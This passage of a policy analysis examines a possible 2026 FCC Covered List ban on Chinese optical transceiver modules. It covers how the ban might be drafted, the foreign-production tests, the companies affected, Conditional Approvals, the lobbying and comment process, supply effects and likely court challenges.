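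Meanwhile, the FCC continues to decide individual cases. In October it allowed hardware changes to an older robotics product that had kept its authorization after the robot listing. *Covered List Roundup* calls this the first such waiver for robotics. The waiver is a somewhat better precedent for transceivers than the router waivers because it shows that the FCC will consider hardware changes to products other than home broadband equipment.

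## Which products and companies would be covered

The government has not explained which transceiver models would count as new, what makes a manufacturer Chinese, or whether companies would get time to adjust. TrendForce noted in I-Connect007 that officials could decide which manufacturers are Chinese by a company's nationality, its presence on the Covered List or the location of its factory.

"New" probably means that a model had no authorization on the day of the listing, because earlier listings worked that way. It would not matter when the company designed or built the product. The law firm Sidley warned in *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) that being in inventory on 28 July did not protect a robot that still lacked authorization. A transceiver company could likewise be left with finished modules that it could not sell in the United States.

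A transition period would depart from recent practice. Sidley contrasted the robot listing, which took effect at once, with the Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, which phases in its bans by model year. AsiaOne reported that American technology executives told White House officials they could need up to a decade to comply with a transceiver ban. The executives have an obvious reason to give a high figure, but two equipment vendors separately told Fierce Network that even a rushed move to American production would take two to three years, and that moving the whole supply chain might take five to ten.

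### Three ways to write the listing

*不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), describes three possible versions of a ban, in which the FCC would list particular companies, all modules made in China, or all modules made outside the United States.

A company listing would follow the model used for Huawei. A footnote to the July version of the Covered List (FCC, 2026) extends each company's entry to its subsidiaries and affiliates. If the FCC listed Innolight, a module from an Innolight subsidiary in Thailand would be covered, as would one from China. Unlisted Chinese manufacturers could continue to sell new models.

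A listing of modules made in China would cover those from an American company's factory there but might leave out those from a Chinese company's factory in Thailand or Malaysia. It would also be new, since all four existing entries based on place of production cover foreign goods in general, not those from one country. 观察者网 cautioned that moving the last step of assembly to Southeast Asia might not be enough to avoid the ban. Customs law often assigns a product to the country where it last changed substantially, but the FCC has no general rule of that kind. The agencies could also consider where a company designed the module and who controls its firmware.

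Listing all foreign-made modules would match the recent entries for routers, robots and inverters. There is also some evidence that officials prefer this approach. According to 观察者网, Reuters reported that the plan might first restrict all new foreign models and then exempt many suppliers from outside China. The listing itself would treat an American company's Malaysian factory and a Chinese company's factory alike, but the exemptions would make it, in effect, a ban on Chinese products.

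The FCC could also combine these versions, as it did in December 2025 when it listed foreign-made drones and, separately, the products of DJI and Autel. According to *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action*, other companies could avoid the listing by building drones in the United States, but DJI and Autel could not, even through a joint venture or by licensing their designs to an American producer. A listing of foreign-made transceivers that also named Innolight would prevent Innolight from avoiding the listing in these ways.

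Any of these versions could cover only modules that meet a minimum speed. Morgan Stanley told clients in October that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese modules capable of 3.2 terabits per second, according to *EXCLUSIVE-Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech* (2026), a Reuters story. Two of Reuters' sources confirmed that officials were considering this threshold. Production of these modules will probably not ramp up until 2028, and they will probably not be widely installed until 2029.

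A 3.2-terabit threshold would amount to a transition period of about two years. Chinese companies could keep introducing new 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules, and American manufacturers would have time to expand. Buyers could also use two 1.6-terabit modules in place of a faster one, though this would require more switch ports and power. But the threshold would be hard to defend as a response to an urgent threat, because slower modules can carry malicious firmware too.

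### What counts as foreign-made

If the agencies chose to list all foreign-made modules, they would need to define "foreign-produced". They have handled this in three ways since December 2025. The drone entry had no definition. According to Sidley, a router is foreign if any major stage of production, including design and development, took place abroad. For robots and inverters, the agencies borrowed a test from the Buy American rules, which govern federal purchasing.

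Under the Buy American test, a product is foreign unless it qualifies as a "domestic end product". To qualify, it must meet two conditions:

- The manufacturer must make it in the United States.
- Domestic components must account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components, or more than 75% for items delivered from 2029 onward.

Suppose a company assembles a module in Texas from $300 of parts. The signal processor costs $100 and comes from a factory in Taiwan. The lasers and other optical parts ($120) and the remaining parts ($80) are all American-made. The domestic share is ($120 + $80) ÷ $300, or about 67%, so the module qualifies through 2028 but would fail in 2029. The company would then need a signal processor made in the United States, because all the other parts are already American-made.

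Components from allied countries do not count as domestic. A Japanese laser lowers a module's domestic-content score as much as a Chinese one of the same price. Sidley noted that the Pentagon's own purchasing rules give credit for components from certain partner countries, but the robot determination did not use those rules.

The Buy American test also does not depend on who owns the company or where its engineers work. White & Case's *US Federal Communications Commission prohibits new foreign-made power inverters and mobile robots* notes that foreign companies' products are not restricted if produced in the United States. A module that a Chinese company designed in Suzhou and built in Texas from mostly American parts would therefore count as domestic under this test, but as foreign under the router definition.

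A module designed in California and assembled in Malaysia would fail both tests, which is why Arnold & Porter expected a listing that followed the recent pattern to include American designs assembled abroad.

The Buy American test is the most likely choice for transceivers. In its August 7 notice, the FCC proposed using the test for all relevant Covered List entries, according to Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). Few modules would pass at first because, as one vendor told Fierce Network, nobody is building transceivers in the United States in volume. Adding foreign-made modules to the list could therefore block almost every new model until the government granted exemptions.

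### Five test cases

The table shows how the three versions would apply to five products, assuming that there is no speed threshold, that the company listing names only Innolight, and that the other two versions name no companies.

| Product | Innolight listed by name | All modules made in China | All foreign-made modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Innolight module made in China | Banned | Banned | Banned |
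| New Innolight module made in Southeast Asia | Banned | Probably allowed, depending on how the agencies define "made" | Banned |
| New Coherent or Lumentum module assembled abroad | Allowed | Allowed unless made in China | Banned without a Conditional Approval |
| New Innolight module made in China, shipped inside another company's switch | Removable module banned; a switch with built-in optics depends on the wording | Removable module banned; a switch with built-in optics probably allowed | Removable module banned; a switch with built-in optics probably allowed |
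| Model authorized before the listing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The American companies Coherent and Lumentum compete with the Chinese module makers. If the FCC listed only those makers, Coherent and Lumentum would gain a large commercial advantage, but a listing of all foreign-made modules would ban their own new products too.

观察者网 described Chinese companies' factories in Southeast Asia as a possible buffer against a ban limited to Chinese production. One vendor told Fierce Network that the industry's supply chains are organized around production in Malaysia or China. If a company made the same model in both countries, a customs officer could not tell from the model number alone whether a shipment was banned.

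A removable module shipped with a switch would probably count as a separate product, so the listing would apply to it directly. The component rule would block optics built into a switch only if the FCC listed Innolight's telecommunications equipment in general.

This gap could grow as switch designs change. Some newer switches use co-packaged optics, which put the parts that convert electricity to light right beside the switch chip instead of in a plug-in module. TrendForce thought the restrictions might extend to these parts and expected a ban to push data center operators toward newer optical technologies. Some buyers might switch to Chinese co-packaged optics unless the agencies included them in the definition along with pluggable modules.

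### The companies with most to lose

Innolight is the most exposed company under every version. In the first quarter of 2026, it earned roughly 12 billion yuan, or 61.7% of its revenue, in the United States, according to The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*. Its shares fell by as much as 16% during trading on the day after the Reuters report. The company had recently raised $8 billion in a Hong Kong share offering, helped by demand for AI hardware.

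Eoptolink earns 96% of its revenue from exports, but that figure covers all foreign sales, so it does not show how much the company depends on American buyers. Its customers include American cloud companies, and it makes the kind of high-speed modules that AI data centers need. If the FCC named only Innolight, Eoptolink might gain some of its rival's orders.

Older models could remain on sale, so both companies would lose their American business gradually. A 3.2-terabit threshold would delay most of the loss until at least 2028.

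### Who might gain

Investors expected American suppliers to benefit. Shares in Coherent, Lumentum and the chipmaker Marvell rose 8% to 10% after the August report, according to The Next Web, which cited the Chinese financial outlet Caixin. Applied Optoelectronics, another American transceiver maker, and Nokia also rose. *US curbs on Chinese data-center optics open orders to non-China suppliers* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, also predicted that manufacturers outside China would win business.

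These gains are less certain than the share prices suggest. Marvell and Lumentum sell parts to Chinese module makers, so they could lose customers under a ban. Neil Shah, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, said Western manufacturers could not replace the Chinese supply within the next year or two. When Reuters reported in November that the ban was moving forward, Coherent's shares rose only 2.2% and Lumentum's 1.5%.

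China could also make it harder for American companies to expand. According to AsiaOne, American companies warned officials that Beijing might ban exports of indium phosphide, a material used to make lasers for transceivers. TrendForce raised a similar concern about wafers made from it. Coherent and Lumentum could then have less material to fill a growing number of orders.

Contract manufacturers outside China may be better placed, because they can build modules for several brands. TrendForce expected American data center operators to shift work to them over time. But if the FCC listed all foreign-made modules, these manufacturers would also need Conditional Approvals for new models unless they moved production to the United States.

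American production would also be more expensive. One of the vendors told Fierce Network that customers expected to pay 5% to 7% more for American-made equipment, while manufacturers expected the premium to be closer to 25%. On a $1,000 module, those estimates differ by $180 to $200. The other vendor feared that a forced move would price its equipment out of the market.

### What the market figures measure

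Reports on the ban give several figures for China's share of the transceiver market, which measure different things. Counterpoint's widely quoted "two-thirds" refers to shipments in 2025, according to *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026), an article on a South Korean news site. Counterpoint's figure for revenue from data communication transceivers was about 60%.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
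|---|---|---|
| About two-thirds | Chinese companies' share of all optical transceivers shipped worldwide in 2025 | Counterpoint, in Kwon |
| About 60% | Chinese companies' share of worldwide revenue from data communication transceivers in 2025 | Counterpoint, in Kwon |
| 56% | Chinese module makers' estimated share of worldwide contract manufacturing capacity in 2026 | TrendForce, in I-Connect007 |
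| 46% | The part of that capacity held by Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group | TrendForce, in I-Connect007 |
| More than 60% | Innolight's and Eoptolink's combined share of the worldwide market for modules of 800 gigabits and above | LightCounting, in The Next Web |

The LightCounting figure is the most relevant to AI data centers because it covers the fast modules they buy. The two-thirds figure also includes slower modules and modules for telephone networks. Chinese companies might have a smaller share of revenue than of shipments because their modules are cheaper, but Counterpoint's two figures also cover different products, so comparing them does not show whether this is true.

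All five figures classify modules by the company's nationality. They do not show how many modules come from factories in China, so they could overstate the immediate effect of a ban limited to Chinese production. They could understate the effect of a listing of all foreign-made modules, because such a listing would also apply to most of the remaining suppliers.

### Innolight and the Pentagon's list

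In June 2026 the Department of War added Innolight to its yearly list of Chinese military companies, known as the Section 1260H list. According to Fierce Network, government contractors may not buy supplies from companies on the list.

The restriction does not stop a private company from importing Innolight modules for its commercial data centers. It could still affect the largest buyers, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the government. They might find it simpler to avoid Innolight altogether than to keep its modules out of government work. In September, a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced a bill that would bar federal agencies from putting Chinese-made transceivers in sensitive systems.

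Being on the Pentagon's list does not put Innolight on the FCC's Covered List, which requires a separate determination about the company's equipment. The updated Covered List that the FCC published on 28 July, after the Pentagon's decision, did not include Innolight.

The Pentagon could make that determination itself. The House Select Committee on China said Innolight "should not be wiring America's data centers", according to *EXCLUSIVE-Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech*. The committee urged the FCC to keep new transceivers with links to China out of American networks, which would affect more companies than Innolight.

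### Conditional Approvals

A Conditional Approval exempts a foreign-made product from the Covered List, so its manufacturer can again seek FCC authorization for new models and changes. The Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security can grant one for drones, routers and inverters, but only the Department of War can grant one for robots. Wiley noted that the Department of War had handled most approvals so far. The FCC announces the results and updates the list.

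Applicants must provide detailed information about themselves and their products. White & Case described three main parts of an application for inverters and robots:

- Corporate structure, including the company's owners, the nationality of its board members and any arrangement that gives foreigners influence over it.
- The supply chain, including a bill of materials, the origin of each component, the design and the firmware, and the reason why nobody already makes the product in the United States.
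- A plan with deadlines for starting or expanding American production, including investment over the next one to five years and quarterly progress reports.

The application is therefore partly an investment commitment. For robots, Sidley added, companies must also state how many people they plan to hire and how many square feet of factory space they will add. A company officer must certify the application. If a company breaks its commitments, the department can end the approval and permanently bar the company from reapplying. The deadline for robot applications is 1 January 2028.

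A transceiver company with plans for an American factory could meet these demands more easily than one that only buys modules from a contractor in Malaysia. But any company involved in producing a device may apply, including several from the same supply chain. Applicants would have to reveal suppliers and costs that they normally keep secret, and the government could still refuse them.

Approvals have come fairly quickly. The FCC listed drones on 22 December 2025 and announced the first drone approvals 86 days later, on 18 March 2026 (FCC, 2026). The first router approvals came within about a month of the routers' listing in March. Transceiver companies might wait longer, because many manufacturers would need approvals at the same time and the department has not reviewed this kind of equipment before.

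At least eight drone companies and five router companies had received approvals by July. By late April, the FCC had approved drone companies including SiFly Aviation, Mobilicom, ScoutDI, Verge Aero and Sees.ai, and router makers including Netgear, Adtran and eero, according to *FCC updates "conditional approval" for two batches of routers and drones* by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. In May, Converge Digest's *FCC Exempts Nokia Wi-Fi 8 Router, Elevon UAS* (2026) reported approvals for Nokia and the drone maker Elevon. A July notice from the FCC (2026) added drones from Exedy and Parallel Flight Technologies and routers from Calix.

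One approval can cover whole product lines, so the number of approved products is much higher than the number of approvals. Netgear's approval covered the many models in its Nighthawk and Orbi ranges, according to DLA Piper's *FCC announces Covered List exemptions for certain routers and UAS* (2026). A similar approval for transceivers could cover all of Coherent's 1.6-terabit modules.

The agencies can also exempt a whole class of products, as they did with toy drones. They could exempt all transceiver modules from American and allied companies on the day of the listing. That would fit the plan that 观察者网 reported, citing Reuters, and would avoid blocking every new foreign-made model while companies waited for individual approvals.

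Approvals are temporary. Router approvals last 18 months, according to Sidley, and Nokia's runs until 31 October 2027. Several drone approvals originally ran only until 31 December 2026. A transceiver company would probably have to show progress on its American factory to get an extension.

Innolight could apply too, but it would probably fail because the Department of War would be judging a company it had just identified as a Chinese military company. A smaller Chinese manufacturer without that label might have a better chance if it promised to build in the United States, although Reuters' sources described exemptions only for companies from outside China.

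## Public comment and the timetable

The public cannot formally comment on a transceiver ban because the FCC has published no proposal and opened no docket for one. There will probably be no chance to comment before a ban takes effect, because the FCC made its recent additions to the Covered List by public notice, effective immediately, without first asking for comments.

Companies can still write to officials or meet with them, and after a listing they can ask the FCC for a waiver or reconsideration. In August and September the FCC took comments on its general equipment rules and on imports of some older drones, but neither proceeding was about banning transceivers.

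### Why listings skip the comment round

The FCC took public comments before it adopted the July component rule, which was its own policy, but it treats an addition to the Covered List as carrying out someone else's decision. In its August notice on inverters, for example, the FCC cited section 2 of the Secure Networks Act and its existing rules for maintaining the list, then announced the Department of War's determination.

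On this view, a comment round would serve little purpose because Congress told the FCC to rely solely on the determination. Even a persuasive comment about cost or supply could not stop the listing. The officials who could act on such a comment work at the White House and the security agencies, and the Act does not require them to consult the public.

Skipping the comment round also prevents a rush for approvals. If the FCC gave two months' warning, transceiver suppliers could complete an SDoC for each new model in that time, and it would then count as an existing model. The leak to Reuters, however, has already given them four months. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many have used that time, because there is no public record of these declarations.

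Without a comment round, mistakes come to light only after a ban is in force. The July definition of inverters covered power equipment that posed no unacceptable security risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. Manufacturers could have pointed this out in comments. Instead, the ban applied for 23 days before the government narrowed it. A similar mistake with transceivers could delay new modules from the American and allied suppliers buyers would turn to.

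Trade groups had complained about the expansion of the Covered List before the transceiver story. On 20 May they wrote to the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr. In the letter, published as the Computer & Communications Industry Association's *Multi Association Letter to Chairman Carr on Covered List Expansion* (2026), they argued that the FCC had gone well beyond the powers Congress gave it and was treating American companies as security risks merely for making products abroad. The FCC added inverters and robots to the list ten weeks after the letter.

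### Letters, meetings and petitions

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobbying group for technology companies, wrote to the FCC before a docket had opened. Its letter, sent on 13 August, nine days after the Reuters report, asked the agency to "refrain from adding optical transceivers" to the list, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story.

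People can also meet privately with FCC officials, but they must disclose meetings about an open proceeding. In the drone case, anyone who argues a position in person must file a memo within two business days. The memo must name everyone at the meeting and summarize the data and arguments presented, though it can refer to earlier filings for points already made there.

The FCC has no transceiver proceeding in which to file such a memo, and its disclosure rules do not cover lobbying at the White House. In September, Microsoft and a few other firms met staff from the National Security Council and the White House's science and technology office, according to the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技. The public learned of the meetings about two months later, when people familiar with them spoke to Reuters. A smaller company without lobbyists in Washington would have had no way to know what the others had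 told the government, or to reply to it.

Once a listing took effect, companies could ask the FCC for waivers. The agency granted another waiver under its router ban at the end of June, and requests were still arriving, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Expands Covered List Ban* (2026). The FCC can also act without a request. On the day it listed inverters and robots, it suspended the rule that would have blocked security patches for models already authorized, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

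Waivers of this kind help with older products, but a manufacturer would need a Conditional Approval to sell a new model. An applicant can argue that its own product is safe, but the approval process is not a forum for disputing the ban as a whole.

A company could make that argument in a petition for reconsideration. Under section 405 of the Communications Act, anyone whose interests are harmed by an FCC decision has 30 days to ask the agency to reconsider it. The staff bureau issues Covered List notices, so a company could also ask the commissioners to review the bureau's decision. Neither request would normally suspend the ban in the meantime.

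Even a successful petition might achieve little. The FCC could correct its own errors, such as a list entry broader than the determination, but it could not overrule the determination. A company that thought the determination was wrong would do better to persuade the department or interagency body that made it.

### The comment rounds that did take place

The August 7 notice appears in the Federal Register at 91 FR 51139, under docket number ET 21-232. The FCC (2026) set deadlines of September 8 for comments and September 21 for replies. The official record classifies the notice as a proposed rule and gives no effective date.

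Ten trade groups, including CCIA and the wireless association CTIA, asked the FCC to extend the deadlines to 6 October for comments and 5 November for replies, arguing that the proposals were complex and would affect much of the economy. On 26 August the FCC extended the reply deadline by one week, to 28 September, and left the comment deadline unchanged. It refused the rest of the request because "national security imperatives require expeditious action". Some law firm briefings still give the old reply deadline of 21 September.

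Transceivers appeared in the notice only as an example of a critical component, and no known September filing discusses a ban on them. The closest is from INCOMPAS (2026), an association whose members build and operate networks and data centers. It warned that equipment delays could slow construction and make it harder for American companies to compete in AI, but it did not mention transceivers in its summary of the filing.

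INCOMPAS also asked the FCC to carry out the security agencies' determinations without expanding them. That would limit what the FCC could do on its own, but if an interagency body made a determination about Chinese transceiver modules, the FCC could still add them to the list without expanding it.

Along with its comments, CCIA (2026) published an estimate that the FCC's Covered List actions in 2026 could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the agency also adopted the proposed rules. A transceiver ban would presumably add to this cost. CCIA wanted the FCC to focus on foreign adversaries instead of restricting products merely because they were made abroad. Under that approach, manufacturers in allied countries could keep selling new transceivers in the United States, but the FCC could still ban Chinese ones.

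Supporters of tighter rules also filed comments. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies submitted its comment on 7 August, the day the notice appeared, and said the FCC was close to its goal but had not yet reached it.

The FCC took comments until 31 August on its proposal to stop imports of certain drones it had already authorized (PS Docket 26-184). It asked whether other equipment could readily replace them, whether Conditional Approvals had produced enough trusted alternatives, and what should happen to devices already on their way to the United States or under contract. Data center operators would want to answer the same questions about transceivers, but they would get a formal chance only if the FCC later tried to stop imports of older modules.

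### When the component rule took effect

The July component rule took effect on 13 October 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*, a briefing by the law firm Lerman Senter, gives 8 September. The FCC said in its August correction that the rule would take effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register.

The earlier date probably comes from counting 30 days from 7 August, when the FCC published the notice of proposed rules. The 30 days end on the Sunday before Labor Day, so the next working day is Tuesday 8 September. But the final rule was published separately, and its effective date of 13 October implies that it appeared on about 10 or 11 September.

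Online marketplaces have longer to comply with the order's requirement to display FCC IDs. The deadline is 1 March 2027 for marketplaces that own or physically handle the products and 1 June 2027 for other third-party listings. These dates matter little for transceivers because most do not have FCC IDs.

### The draft from September to December

The publication of the final rule probably explains a burst of reassuring headlines in mid-September. *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026), published in the Taiwanese newspaper DIGITIMES on 15 September, opened with the ban on components from companies on the Covered List. Chinese transceivers had avoided that ban, but officials were still working on the separate measure that Reuters had described in August.

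AsiaOne noted that the 3.2-terabit threshold Morgan Stanley described in October could avoid antagonizing either American companies or Beijing while giving American manufacturers time to expand. The point about Beijing is the closest the recent reports come to linking the draft with US-China relations, and none of them connects the draft to a particular round of trade talks.

On 10 November, Reuters reported the lobbying by Microsoft and others. Neither the White House nor the FCC responded to its questions. China's embassy accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress Chinese companies. By 18 November, people briefed on the matter were saying the administration intended to go ahead anyway.

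### The supply argument

Microsoft has 35 data centers under construction in the United States and another 134 planned, according to figures from the market intelligence company Cleanview that AsiaOne cited. The largest data centers could plausibly need millions of transceivers. A site with 400,000 accelerators connected through three layers of switches would need 2.4 million if every link used fiber.

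John Miller, ITI's general counsel, told Reuters that a ban threatened to "grind" data center construction "to a halt". He said many cloud companies have already bought the AI chips they need, and those chips could sit unused without transceivers to connect them. Microsoft and its allies told officials that the delay could irreparably damage America's lead over China in AI.

An equipment vendor who spoke anonymously to Fierce Network went further, predicting that a ban would leave "virtually nothing" under construction in the United States. But neither the vendor nor Miller knew what the ban would cover.

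These predictions fit a ban on all Chinese modules much better than a ban on new models. Under the narrower ban, companies that have already bought their chips could connect them with modules the FCC has already authorized, which they could keep importing. A 3.2-terabit threshold would have even less effect at first. The industry's warning is more convincing for 1.6-terabit modules, because a new version could need a fresh authorization just as data centers were ordering it in large numbers.

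Prices could rise even if construction continued. An analyst told Fierce Network that transceivers were already in tight supply and that a disruption would push up prices sharply for everyone, not only the largest cloud companies. Broadband and wireless companies might suffer more because they have less buying power. One of the vendors compared this to the shortage of memory chips, in which large AI companies have outbid smaller customers.

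Estimates of the time needed to replace Chinese supply range from about a year to a decade, mainly because they measure different things. The shortest, from Counterpoint's Neil Shah and China's Science and Technology Daily, are minimums: periods within which Western companies could not close the gap. The vendors' longest estimate covers moving the entire supply chain, not just starting production in the United States.

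A new factory would need expensive equipment, trained workers, and either nearby component suppliers or a reliable way to ship parts in. Much of the skilled workforce is in Southeast Asia. Customers then have to test and approve the new modules before buying them in bulk. Sameh Boujelbene of the research firm Dell'Oro told Fierce Network it was unclear whether suppliers outside China had the capacity or the customer-approved supply chain to take over in the near term.

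If the government exempted allied suppliers, they could expand existing plants in Malaysia or Thailand, which should be quicker than starting production in Texas.

### The case for going ahead

Supporters of a ban mostly accept that the United States depends on Chinese transceivers and see this as a reason to act. The House Select Committee on China responded to the news about Microsoft by urging the FCC to press ahead. The Foundation for American Innovation, whose report on China's leverage called attention to the dependence, also found that Coherent and Lumentum were too small to replace the Chinese suppliers. Microsoft can use that finding to argue that a ban would cause shortages, and the committee to argue that the dependence will deepen if the government waits.

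In the drone case, the FCC said that American drone manufacturers had attracted billions of dollars in investment since the December 2025 listing. It tentatively concluded that if its new proposal reduced supply, the shortage might encourage enough further investment to offset the harm. Supporters of the transceiver ban could make the same argument, especially if a 3.2-terabit threshold gave investors two years to build. But the FCC was discussing nine small drone companies, and a shortage of transceivers would do far more damage while new factories were being built.

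Some people in the industry would accept a ban if the government helped pay for the move. One analyst told Fierce Network that the right approach was a ban combined with incentives, citing the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories in the United States. One of the vendors preferred the approach of the government's $42.5 billion broadband program. Officials in that program asked manufacturers what they could realistically make in the United States, and manufacturers knew that customers would pay more for American equipment. Neither the August nor the November Reuters story mentioned subsidies as part of the plan.

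Officials could still meet their goal of publishing the measure in 2026, because a listing does not require a round of public comment. The table separates what the government has done from what the press and lobbyists have reported.

| Date (2026) | Official acts | Press reports and lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | FCC adopts the component rule and the notice of further proposals | |
| 28 July | FCC lists foreign-made inverters and robots | |
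| 4 August | | Reuters reports that the FCC is drafting a transceiver ban |
| 7 August | FCC publishes the August 7 notice | |
| 13 August | | ITI asks the FCC not to list transceivers |
| 20 August | FCC narrows the inverter entry | |
| 26 August | FCC extends the reply deadline for the August 7 notice by a week | |
| 31 August | Comments close on certain older drones | |
| 8 September | Comments close on the August 7 notice | |
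| 15 September | | Lee and Cheng report that Chinese transceivers have avoided FCC curbs |
| September (day not reported) | Members of Congress introduce a bill to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive government systems | Microsoft and other companies meet White House officials |
| 28 September | Reply comments close on the August 7 notice | |
| 13 October | Component rule takes effect | |
| 22 October | FCC blocks two devices with HiSilicon chips | |
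| October (day not reported) | | Morgan Stanley tells clients about a possible 3.2-terabit threshold |
| 10 November | | Reuters reports the lobbying and confirms that officials are considering the threshold |
| 18 November | | People briefed on the plan say the administration intends to proceed |
| Early December | No known FCC proposal, docket or listing for transceivers | |

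## Whether a ban would survive in court

A ban on new Chinese transceivers would probably survive a lawsuit if the FCC acted on a proper national security determination. Since 2021, federal appeals courts have repeatedly upheld FCC actions against Chinese companies, and judges rarely question the government's view of what is dangerous. A challenger would have a better chance arguing that Congress did not allow the FCC to list the equipment. No court is known to have ruled on a listing that covers equipment based on where it was produced.

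### The court record

| Case | What the FCC did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei v. FCC (Fifth Circuit, 2021) | Barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on equipment from companies it considered a security threat | FCC won |
| China Telecom v. FCC (D.C. Circuit, 2022) | Ended a Chinese carrier's right to operate in the United States | FCC won |
| Hikvision v. FCC (D.C. Circuit, April 2024) | Stopped authorizing equipment on the Covered List | FCC won, except on the meaning of "critical infrastructure" |
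| China Unicom v. FCC (Ninth Circuit, late 2024) | Ended another Chinese carrier's right to operate | FCC won |
| Hikvision v. FCC, second case (D.C. Circuit) | Gave itself the power to stop imports of models it had already authorized | No known decision |
| DJI v. FCC (Ninth Circuit) | Listed DJI's products and foreign-made drones | No known decision |

The FCC relies on the Huawei and China Telecom rulings for the principle that the "public interest" Congress told it to serve includes national security. The FCC's *Brief for Respondents* (2026), filed in Hikvision's second lawsuit, quotes the Fifth Circuit's remark that assessing risks to telecom networks "falls in the FCC's wheelhouse". But those two cases concerned federal subsidies and a carrier's right to operate, not whether private companies could import hardware with their own money.

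The 2024 Hikvision case is a closer precedent. Hikvision and Dahua, which make surveillance cameras, argued that their products did not belong on the Covered List. Judge Pan (2024), writing for a three-judge panel, rejected that argument in *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. She reasoned that Congress knew the cameras were on the list when it passed the Secure Equipment Act in November 2021, and so approved the list as it then stood. That reasoning would not protect a new entry for transceivers, which Congress could not have approved in 2021.

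The companies did win on one point, the definition of "critical infrastructure". For Hikvision and Dahua, the ban depends partly on whether customers use the cameras to guard such infrastructure, which the FCC had defined to include anything "connected to" 16 sectors of the economy or 55 national functions. At the hearing, the FCC's lawyer could not name any infrastructure that the definition left out. The court called the definition "unjustifiably broad" and vacated it, so it lost its legal force and the FCC had to write another. The FCC adopted a replacement in July 2026, more than two years later. The ban on authorizing the cameras stayed in place throughout, so the ruling probably did little for the companies' sales.

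In June 2024, less than three months after the Hikvision ruling, the Supreme Court overruled Chevron, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even if they preferred another one. Under the new ruling, Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo, judges must use their "independent judgment" to interpret the law, though they may still consider the agency's view.

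The change would help a challenger dispute what "communications equipment" means, but not whether transceivers are dangerous, because courts still tend to defer to the government on security risks. Pan cited an earlier case in which the D.C. Circuit had declined to second-guess the FCC's judgment about Chinese access to information. Cignal AI's argument that transceivers pose no real security risk would probably carry little weight in court, even if it is technically sound.

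### Modules inside private data centers

The Secure Networks Act covers only equipment "essential" to broadband service. A manufacturer or cloud company could argue that a module inside a private AI cluster fails that test and therefore cannot be on the list.

Hikvision and Dahua made a similar argument about their cameras. Pan did not need to answer it, because Congress had approved the 2021 list, and she wrote that the court took no view on the FCC's authority under the Secure Networks Act. A transceiver company could therefore raise the question again.

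The government's best answer is that the FCC lists equipment by type, regardless of where customers install it. Telephone and internet companies use optical transceivers in their own networks, and a customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a module where it will end up. The FCC could argue that if transceivers qualify as a type, every transceiver module qualifies. The Hikvision and Dahua entries do depend on how customers use the equipment, but Congress wrote those limits itself.

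The government could also point out that Congress passed the Secure Equipment Act without correcting the FCC's broad definition of communications equipment. The FCC had adopted that definition in 2020, a fact its lawyers stressed in the first Hikvision case, according to Communications Litigation Today's *Government Defends FCC Against Dahua, Hikvision Equipment Challenge* (2023). But the court expressly left open whether Congress had approved the FCC's interpretations along with the list.

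This is probably the strongest objection to a transceiver listing, because it concerns the meaning of a law, no court has settled the question, and courts no longer automatically defer to the FCC's definition after Loper Bright. The objection would be even stronger against a ban covering only 3.2-terabit modules, because most early buyers would probably be AI data centers.

A challenger might win only part of the case. A court could leave the ban in place for modules sold to communications companies and lift it for those sold for private clusters. The FCC might then require manufacturers to show how they would keep the two markets separate before it authorized their modules, much as it does with Hikvision's cameras.

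### The power over radio devices

A challenger could also argue that the FCC is using its technical power over radio interference for a purpose that Congress never intended.

This objection is weak against an ordinary Covered List entry. Pan wrote that the Secure Equipment Act removed "any doubt" about the FCC's power to stop authorizing listed equipment. The objection would matter much more if the FCC banned transceivers without a determination or later stopped imports of older models.

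Hikvision is challenging the FCC's power over older models in its second lawsuit, filed on 3 December 2025. The company argues that the FCC may consider only radio interference when it decides what to authorize. It also argues that Congress never let the agency use the Covered List to pull authorized equipment off the market (Dreid, 2026, *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says*, Law360).

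The dispute depends partly on section 302 of the Communications Act, which lets the FCC make reasonable rules "governing the interference potential of devices". Hikvision reads those words as limiting the rules to interference, while the FCC reads them as only describing which devices it may regulate. The FCC cites a 1943 Supreme Court decision, which held that the agency's powers are not limited to technical and engineering problems.

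Hikvision's reading seems closer to the wording, because "governing" describes the rules, not the devices. But the FCC has a better argument in a different law, the Secure Equipment Act. There, Congress told the agency not to deal with existing authorizations in its first set of rules, but expressly left it free to adopt rules for revoking them later. Congress would have had little reason to preserve that option if the FCC lacked the power.

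Hikvision also cites a 2005 case in which the D.C. Circuit struck down FCC rules on how digital video recorders handled programs after receiving them. The court held that the FCC could regulate such equipment only while it was engaged in communication. The FCC answers that it has authority over the import and sale of devices that emit radio energy. That argument would cover optical transceivers, which are also engaged in communication whenever they carry data.

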